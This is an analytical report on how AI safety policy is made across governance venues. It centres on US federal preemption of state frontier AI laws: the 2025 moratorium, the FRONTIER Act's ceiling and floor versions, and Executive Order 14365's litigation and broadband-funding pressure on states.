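# How AI safety policy is shaped across national and international governance venues

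## Who holds which powers over frontier AI

AI safety policy consists of the laws, executive orders, testing programmes and international commitments through which public authorities try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. US state legislatures, Congress, the White House and its agencies, the European Union, the governments of China and Britain, and a changing set of international forums all shape it. Each is a venue, meaning a body or forum with some authority over AI policy. Venues differ in what they can require and of whom, and in how long they take to act. A decision in one often expands or limits what the others can do.

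Political scientists call such an arrangement multi-level governance, meaning that local, national and international bodies share authority over one subject. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), in *Multilevel Governance*, define authority as the competence to make binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. They write that central states have lost some of this authority to international institutions and regions over the past seventy years. Many AI policy instruments meet only half of this definition. Governments may accept a summit declaration as legitimate and remain free to ignore it. An executive order binds federal officials as soon as the president signs it, even when opponents argue that he had no power to issue it.

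Hooghe and Marks (2003), in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?*, distinguish two ways of dividing authority. In Type I, a few levels of government nest inside each other. Each level deals with many subjects, usually has its own assembly, executive and courts, and lasts for decades. In Type II, many single-task bodies have overlapping memberships and come and go as they are needed. Their example is the American special district, which may run only a water supply or an airport. Metropolitan Houston had 665 of these districts in 1992.

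General-purpose governments and task-specific bodies both shape AI policy. Some of the governments sit inside others, as California does in the United States, and Bavaria does in Germany and the European Union. All of them deal with AI as one subject among hundreds, and courts can settle whose law prevails. The task-specific bodies include the Group of Seven's Hiroshima Process for advanced AI, a UN scientific panel, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies from several countries for joint testing. No court decides which of these bodies takes precedence, and a state may join several of them or none. Some offices don't fit neatly into either category. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, each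 have one job, but both belong to the Commerce Department and answer to the president.

The task-specific bodies are the less durable ones. Hooghe and Marks report that of the 1,063 international governmental organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 were left ten years later. The AI bodies are young but already changing. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that both had new names two years later. The network that connects them has since dropped "safety" from its name too.

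When authority is divided, jurisdictions have to bargain whenever one's policy affects the others. Hooghe and Marks, drawing on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, argue that the effort this takes grows exponentially with the number of parties. Policy on frontier AI affects other jurisdictions more than policy on most subjects does, because a company trains a model once and can then sell it nearly everywhere.

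### Frontier AI and compute thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A frontier developer is a company that trains them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a smaller group in China that includes DeepSeek and Alibaba. "Most capable" is not a test a lawyer can apply, so legislators have tended to set a numerical threshold. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by researchers at Chinese institutions, still defines the frontier by capability and sets no number, on the grounds that the frontier moves.

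A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) per token (a fragment of training text). A model that uses one trillion parameters for every token therefore crosses 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Capability would be a more direct criterion, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments settle for computation as a proxy because people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. A developer knows its computing budget beforehand, so a duty can apply before the model exists.

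Two training-compute thresholds matter most. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model with systemic risk, which carries extra safety duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same threshold as SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the EU threshold and below the Californian one. Several laws also reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

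A compute threshold measures how much computation is used to train a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Belfield acknowledges that such thresholds assume capability will keep rising with compute. The case for them would weaken if better algorithms achieved the same capability with fewer operations. The EU has hedged against this by letting the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers already in the statute. The Commission may also designate further models as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as capability evaluations, the number of users or the tools a model can operate.

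### Why some governments have more leverage

Frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American firm, is the dominant designer. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear material. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list had between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chain had 1 to 3.

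Because a few firms dominate frontier AI and its supply chain, the governments that host them have the most leverage. The United States has most of the leading developers, the leading chip designer and the largest cloud companies, so it can influence both developers and their suppliers. The Netherlands can influence the supply of chipmaking machines and Taiwan the supply of chips, but neither hosts a frontier developer. The EU's leverage comes mainly from the customers AI firms want to reach there.

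Most other states have less power over frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies economies that host no developer above the 10^26 line. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both firms below the line. Each jurisdiction in the sample "must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study's dataset are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

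Chesterman thinks that accounts of this kind still overstate governments' power. He grants that states can regulate markets and cut off chips, but argues that private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) likewise finds that control over frontier AI is divided among several partly independent centres, each with its own means of control. Both are right that firms decide first, but the law determines who can overrule them afterwards, and that power is usually limited by territory. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI models in use, notes that a national regulator has direct authority over companies inside its territory but not outside it, so a foreign provider comes under its rules only by selling into that market.

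### What each venue can do in law

US states can regulate AI under their police power, the general authority to protect health, safety and welfare that the Constitution leaves to them. Their laws have practical force because of the size of the market and, in California's case, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national rule, counted 1,134 AI bills on all topics in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, says that states act because Congress has not (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

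Congress has broader powers than any other American venue. It can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, attach conditions to federal money, and override state law. It has also used its powers least, and has not yet passed a frontier AI statute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists many bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still be short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

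The president can direct federal agencies immediately, but he needs authority from the Constitution or an existing statute to impose new duties on private companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) makes this point about the past year's federal moves against state AI laws, which consisted of an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. The next president can also undo a president's orders. Chesterman recalls that the Biden administration put controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the trained values that make up a model) in January 2025, and that its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

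Among the agencies, BIS has the most coercive power, because export-control law lets it require companies to get a licence before they ship chips or technology abroad. It can move quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on overseas data centres, and on 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. CAISI tests models, develops standards and publishes findings, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Federal scrutiny of models before release was still voluntary when Chesterman wrote in October 2026.

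The EU's power to regulate AI comes from its treaties, which let it harmonise rules for its internal market. The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Article 88* of the EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 slightly extended the AI Office's role to include overseeing AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force, strengthening AI Office*.

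The AI Office's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other venue has a comparable set of powers aimed specifically at frontier models. The powers took effect more than five years after the Commission's 2021 proposal, while the July amendments took about eight months.

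China regulates AI centrally through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which often acts jointly with ministries. These bodies can issue binding measures without waiting for the national legislature to pass an AI law, and they tend to regulate one kind of service at a time. The World Internet Conference lists measures on generative AI services, labels for synthetic content and human-like interaction, and guidance on AI agents. The regulators published the last two within about a month of each other in spring 2026. Their generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a foreign developer that offers nothing there is largely unaffected.

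Britain has a strong testing body for frontier AI but no statute specific to the technology. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, but no law obliges developers to hand over their models or act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample likewise lacked the power to act on its findings. Parliament could impose these obligations on developers in Britain through an ordinary act.

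International bodies have only the authority that states consent to give them. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, binds the states that ratify it. Most other international AI governance is soft law, meaning written commitments that no court or agency can enforce. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that even where companies and campaigners take part, states still control the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted seven states that had joined all seven of the main initiatives, and more than a hundred that had joined none. States are still creating new forums, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

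| Venue | Source of authority | What it can compel | Whom it reaches | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | Police power | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, fines | Companies that do business in the state | Months, within a legislative session |
| US Congress | Power over interstate and foreign commerce; spending | Almost anything within the Constitution, including an end to state rules | The whole country, and exports from it | Usually years; the annual defence bill offers a yearly opening |
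| President and agencies | Existing statutes and the president's own constitutional powers | Export licences, terms of federal contracts, penalties under existing law | Federal bodies, contractors, exporters, foreign buyers of US technology | Days or weeks for orders and listings; months for full rulemaking |
| European Union | Treaty power over the internal market | Documents, model access, corrective measures, fines | Anyone who places a model on the EU market | Years for a new law; about eight months for the 2026 amendments |
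| China | Central regulators under national law | Security assessments, registration, content labels | Services for the public in mainland China | Months, sometimes less |
| United Kingdom | Parliament; no frontier statute yet | Nothing specific to frontier models; testing rests on cooperation | Developers who agree to take part | At once for tests, if developers give access; a year or more for a statute |
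| International bodies | Consent of states | Little, outside treaties | States that sign, and companies only through them | Months for a declaration; years for a treaty |

### How one venue acts on another

Venues affect each other in four ways: they displace, pressure and copy one another, and they set conditions on access. Displacement is the most drastic because one venue's law deprives another's of effect. Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, and EU regulations override conflicting national laws. Displacement requires a hierarchy that courts will enforce, so it happens only among nested governments, and no UN body can void an act of Congress.

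A venue that cannot displace a rule can still pressure the government that made it by making the rule harder to keep. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 left state AI laws in force but told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over them, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund. Such a threat can work even if its legal basis is weak, because a legislature may give way long before a judge rules.

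A government can copy another's rules without being under its authority or threatened by it. Under a bill that Fiefia proposed in Utah, AI developers would have had to make their safety plans public, tell the state about incidents and leave whistleblowers unpunished. California's SB 53 already covers all three in some form. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results Congress can build on. Schwab and colleagues describe the same process across borders, where neighbours adopt the texts of regional rule-makers.

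A government conditions access when it controls something companies need and attaches terms to it. The EU controls access to its market, so a developer that wants to sell there must accept the AI Office's supervision. The United States controls access to chips, so a foreign buyer that needs Nvidia's best products may first need a licence from BIS. Withholding grants from a state differs because it affects a government directly, whereas market and chip conditions affect companies first and their home governments only afterwards. Conditioning access is the one relation that depends almost wholly on economic weight, because a frontier developer can decline to sell in a small country that writes the same conditions into its law.

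## How federal law can displace state AI law

Congress can preempt a state's AI law without the state's consent because the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. The clause determines which of two valid laws prevails, but it does not grant any power to legislate. A federal rule can therefore displace state law only if Congress enacted it under one of its powers, usually the power to regulate interstate commerce, or if an agency issued it under authority that Congress delegated.

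### Three routes to preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces, so courts mainly have to interpret the wording. In field preemption, courts infer that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states cannot add their own rules, even ones that agree with federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry federal registration papers, even though federal law already penalised the same conduct. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

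Field and conflict preemption are currently of little use against state frontier AI laws, because both require a federal scheme to compare the state law with, and Congress has not enacted one for frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, nevertheless voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override statutes such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast.

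EPIC has the stronger argument about the statement itself. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot preempt state law unless Congress gives it that power. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets existing law and creates no new duties, so the FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular state law conflicts with a statute or a binding rule. Likewise, an executive order can direct officials to sue a state, but a judge still needs a basis in federal law to rule against that state.

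Congress's power to displace state law also has limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. A valid preemption clause must give private parties duties or rights under federal law. A statute that sets federal rules for AI developers easily meets this requirement, but one that only bans state AI laws is open to legal challenge.

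### Attempts without a federal replacement

The first serious attempt to displace state AI law was a moratorium in the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with exceptions for generally applicable laws and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The bill was going through reconciliation, which avoids the Senate filibuster but allows only provisions that affect the budget. The moratorium's supporters in the Senate therefore made it a condition of federal broadband money, so a state could have kept its laws by refusing the money.

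On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The tally overstates the opposition, because a compromise had already collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Republican leaders tried next, in late 2025, to attach preemption to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, which Congress was almost certain to pass, but left it out for lack of support.

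After Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, the White House returned to Congress with a legislative framework, published on 20 March 2026, that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was a request and did not itself displace any state law. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the framework's urgency and warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

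### The Great American AI Act

The next proposal combined federal duties with limits on state power. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over activity at or after a model's deployment.

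In return, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework (a written plan for finding and managing severe risks) and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them.

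Commentators disagreed about whether the draft would displace the three existing state laws on the subject, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could preempt all three, whereas the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says that it would not override them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's own office said the draft would "federalize" the three laws. That supports the law firm's reading, since developers would have owed similar duties to the federal government instead of the states. Her office also named two other Californian targets, AB 2013 on summaries of training data and parts of SB 942 on watermarks for AI-generated content.

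Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the consumer group Public Citizen opposed it. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They predicted that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures".

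If the draft had been filed as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters instead split it up and made the frontier safety provisions a separate bill.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts them by size. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate. Every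 frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Section 9 deals with state law. It defines three covered subject areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks, including a developer's policies, test results and thresholds
- audits and verification by third parties
- reports of safety incidents to government

Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. This is ceiling preemption, because it displaces stricter state laws along with weaker ones. The ceiling in the introduced bill is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it would last until Congress repealed it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but it fits the June draft better.

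Four savings clauses list what states may still do. States may enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They may regulate companies and people who deploy or use AI, provided they put no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release. They may protect minors from harm caused by AI systems, and they may set rules for how their own governments buy and use AI.

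These provisions would preempt some parts of a law like Utah's HB 286, a bill by Fiefia that died in the state senate in 2026, but not others. Utah could not impose the bill's public safety plan or its 15-day deadline for incident reports, because both fall within the covered areas. The child protection plan for chatbots would survive under the clause on minors. The right for whistleblowers to sue appears to survive too, because employment protection is not among the three areas. A state ban on releasing unsafe models would also fall outside those areas, since it would require no disclosure, audit or report, but a developer could still argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

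The meanings of "new" and "developer" are both open to litigation. "New" might mean adopted after the federal statute, in which case SB 53 would survive, or additional to the federal duties, in which case it would not. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A judge might consult that summary but would have to apply the text. "Developer" is also unclear, because the bill excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer", and OpenAI both builds its models and sells access to them. A rule about how ChatGPT treats its users could therefore count as a permitted rule for a deployer or a forbidden one for a developer.

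The ceiling would also sometimes displace a state duty when no federal duty was in force. Section 9 would apply from enactment, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework and complete their first audit. The gap would be permanent for a company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but falls short of the revenue or spending threshold. No state could make that company publish a framework on catastrophic risk, and the federal bill would not require one either. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, for example as compelled speech under the First Amendment, the ban on state versions might remain, because nothing in Section 9 makes the ceiling depend on the federal duties staying valid.

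States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The US attorney general could intervene in such a suit, and a federal suit over the same violations would suspend it. States could enforce only the Commerce Department's version of the rules, even if they disagreed with the department about how strict the rules should be.

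### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new section-by-section summary of the bill, which changes the type of preemption to what the summary calls "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that are weaker than it is and leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast notes that the full text of the new version has not been published. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version also widens incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

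Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only that the House had referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. H.R. 9925 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it. If it lapses, Trahan would have to introduce the floor version as a new bill, in a House with a Democratic majority but under a president who has asked for a minimal standard.

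To see the practical difference, suppose a state requires every frontier developer to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether it follows that framework.

| State duty | Ten-year moratorium (House text, 2025) | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Floor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Unenforceable for ten years; no federal duty | Displaced; large developers owe a federal framework after a year | Stands if it is more protective than the federal duty |
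| Annual independent audit | Unenforceable for ten years; no federal duty | Displaced; large developers owe a federal annual audit after a year | Stands if, for example, the audit goes deeper or covers more firms |

The moratorium would have left both duties in law but made them unenforceable. The Senate's version would have done so only in states that accepted the broadband money.

If courts read "new" as Trahan's office did in July, the bill as introduced would displace both state duties, because the framework duty falls within the first covered area and the audit duty within the second. A large developer would have much the same obligations under federal law, but the state could not add to them, for example by requiring an audit of whether the framework is adequate. The federal annual audit checks only compliance with the framework, and the bill requires a test of adequacy only for very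 large developers.

Under the floor version, the state could keep requiring an audit of adequacy for every frontier developer. It is less clear whether it could keep an audit requirement identical to the federal one, because the summary contrasts stronger laws with weaker ones and doesn't address equal ones. The answer would make little difference, since one audit could satisfy both requirements.

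A state law is harder to compare with a federal one when it is stricter in one respect and looser in another. A state might require reports within 15 days but cover many more kinds of incident than a federal law with a 72-hour deadline. Somebody has to decide whether such a law is "more protective" as a whole or only in part. Federal health privacy rules define what counts as a "more stringent" state law and leave courts to apply the definition, while the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy gives the decision to a federal agency. Leaving it to an agency is quicker, but it would let an administration hostile to state AI laws decide which of them stay in force.

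### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling argue that state laws multiply the cost of compliance. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backs the bill, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. At the December panel, Schruers cited a conflict in some online safety laws, which require age verification while restricting the personal information a company could use to verify age. He added that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

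These are fair complaints about technology law in general, but they have little bearing on frontier safety. The frontier laws mainly burden companies that can afford enormous training runs, and so far the laws resemble each other. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the June draft closely followed an approach common to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. All three let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard that is substantially equivalent or stricter, according to *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. For those duties, a good federal rule would end most of the duplication without preemption. A federal ceiling would matter mainly where the federal rule was weaker than state law, or where states had not yet legislated.

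Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this, or 94 percent, is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Federal revenue is roughly 17 percent of US output, so the estimate implies that removing state laws would add about $3.3 trillion in output over the decade, or close to 1 percent of GDP every year.

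AI may well add that much to the economy, but the estimate's assumption that state laws would otherwise prevent this is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast points out that the adoption and productivity assumptions are CCIA's own. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave most of them alone. Congress can therefore learn almost nothing from the estimate about the value of Section 9.

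The interstate argument is stronger. A developer trains a model once, so a Californian rule about testing affects the product used by people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. The Supreme Court does not strike down a state law for such effects alone. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which farmers raise in other states. So if it is a problem that one state makes choices for the whole country, Congress has to solve it. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts this for catastrophic risks.

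### The case against a ceiling

Opponents of preemption object most strongly when Congress offers nothing in return. That objection was decisive against the 2025 moratorium, but it has less force against the FRONTIER Act, which would impose several duties as demanding as the states' own. Critics of the June draft still thought this was a bad trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Her point has some support even in the narrower July bill, which leaves a one-year gap and has no framework duty for developers below the "large" line, although Congress could fix both with a few lines.

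A ceiling also stops states from experimenting. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress stalled. The federal proposals support his view, since their drafters took the framework, the transparency report and the incident report from laws that states had already tried. The next idea of that kind would have to start in Congress, unless it fell outside the three covered areas. The July bill fixes the list of areas permanently, even though its drafters revised their own June draft in less than two months.

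A floor would let states keep experimenting, but companies would not know which state laws applied until an agency or a court had compared them with the federal one, and the industry could still face several different standards. The ceiling would also produce litigation, over the meaning of "new", "developer" and "release", and a state that lost would have no power left to act. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggests that Congress match the strongest protections in state law and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. Companies would then have something close to one standard for as long as the federal protections were at least as strong as the states'. If they became weaker than some states wanted, those states could go further without waiting for Congress.

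## How the White House presses states without a statute

A president cannot repeal a state law, but he can put pressure on states not to pass or keep one. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after the Senate had struck out the ten-year moratorium and House leaders had left preemption out of the defence bill. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until Congress enacts one, it directs the Justice Department, two parts of the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions to act against state laws that conflict with that aim.

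| Body | Task under the order | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; the department has backed company suits in Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
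| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of Commerce | Deny states with listed laws part of their federal broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Money on hold; no known rule on which states lose it |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts state ones | 90 days after Commerce's list | Deadline apparently not yet running |
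| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal deception law preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; apparently not final |

The order also directs every agency to consider making its discretionary grants conditional on a state's binding promise not to enforce such laws. Section 8 lists subjects that the White House's legislative proposal must leave to the states, including child safety, data centres and state procurement. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the White House from lobbying against one.

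### Lawsuits against state laws

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in an internal memo. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the memo gives three grounds for challenging a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is otherwise illegal. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force did not change what any AI company had to do, since only a court can block a state law.

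Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, told MS NOW that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*). That overstates the case, because the Justice Department can ask a judge to enforce the Constitution against a state without any AI statute, and a federal court later let it do so in Colorado.

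The argument about interstate commerce relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts infer from Congress's power over commerce. It stops states from unduly obstructing interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. The Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling confirmed that a state law's effects on business elsewhere are not enough to strike it down. A challenger must usually show that the law favours local firms, or that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, a comparison known as the *Pike* test. Favouritism would be hard to prove against California's SB 53, because many of the companies that bear its costs are Californian. The *Pike* test leaves more room for argument, but three justices in the pork case doubted that judges could weigh such different costs and benefits.

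Free speech gives the administration a stronger argument against frontier safety laws, which mostly require companies to publish or report information. The order tells the Commerce Department to list state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. SB 53 may survive a similar challenge, because a plan for preventing catastrophic accidents is less politically charged than a policy on hate speech, and courts give states more latitude to require factual disclosures from businesses. But the administration would have a serious case.

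The Justice Department has so far focused on cases that do not concern frontier safety laws. In August 2026 it supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case between other parties. The department also joined a suit that xAI had already brought in Colorado.

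### Broadband money

In 2021 Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) to extend fast internet service. About $21 billion will be left after construction, partly because the administration drove down building costs. States had planned to spend it on other things, such as helping people to get online. The order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

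In theory, a state that dislikes the conditions can refuse the money, but the power to set those conditions belongs to Congress. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised it. House Democrats made a similar objection to the BEAD condition in a March 2026 letter, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026), which called it "a clear impoundment of appropriated funds", meaning a refusal to spend money as Congress directed. The administration can reply that the 2021 act gives NTIA some discretion over how states use leftover funds, but deciding which states qualify on the basis of their AI laws is a much broader power.

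*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) would require even Congress to state the condition clearly and relate it to the purpose of the grant. To establish that relation, the order directs NTIA to describe how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects, but it is hard to see how a safety plan for a frontier model would delay a fibre cable in rural Missouri. The condition is also unclear. At a hearing in April, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the standard was simply "Don't legislate or do any policymaking in the AI space". Lutnick answered that states and the department should work out "best practices" together, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'* (2026).

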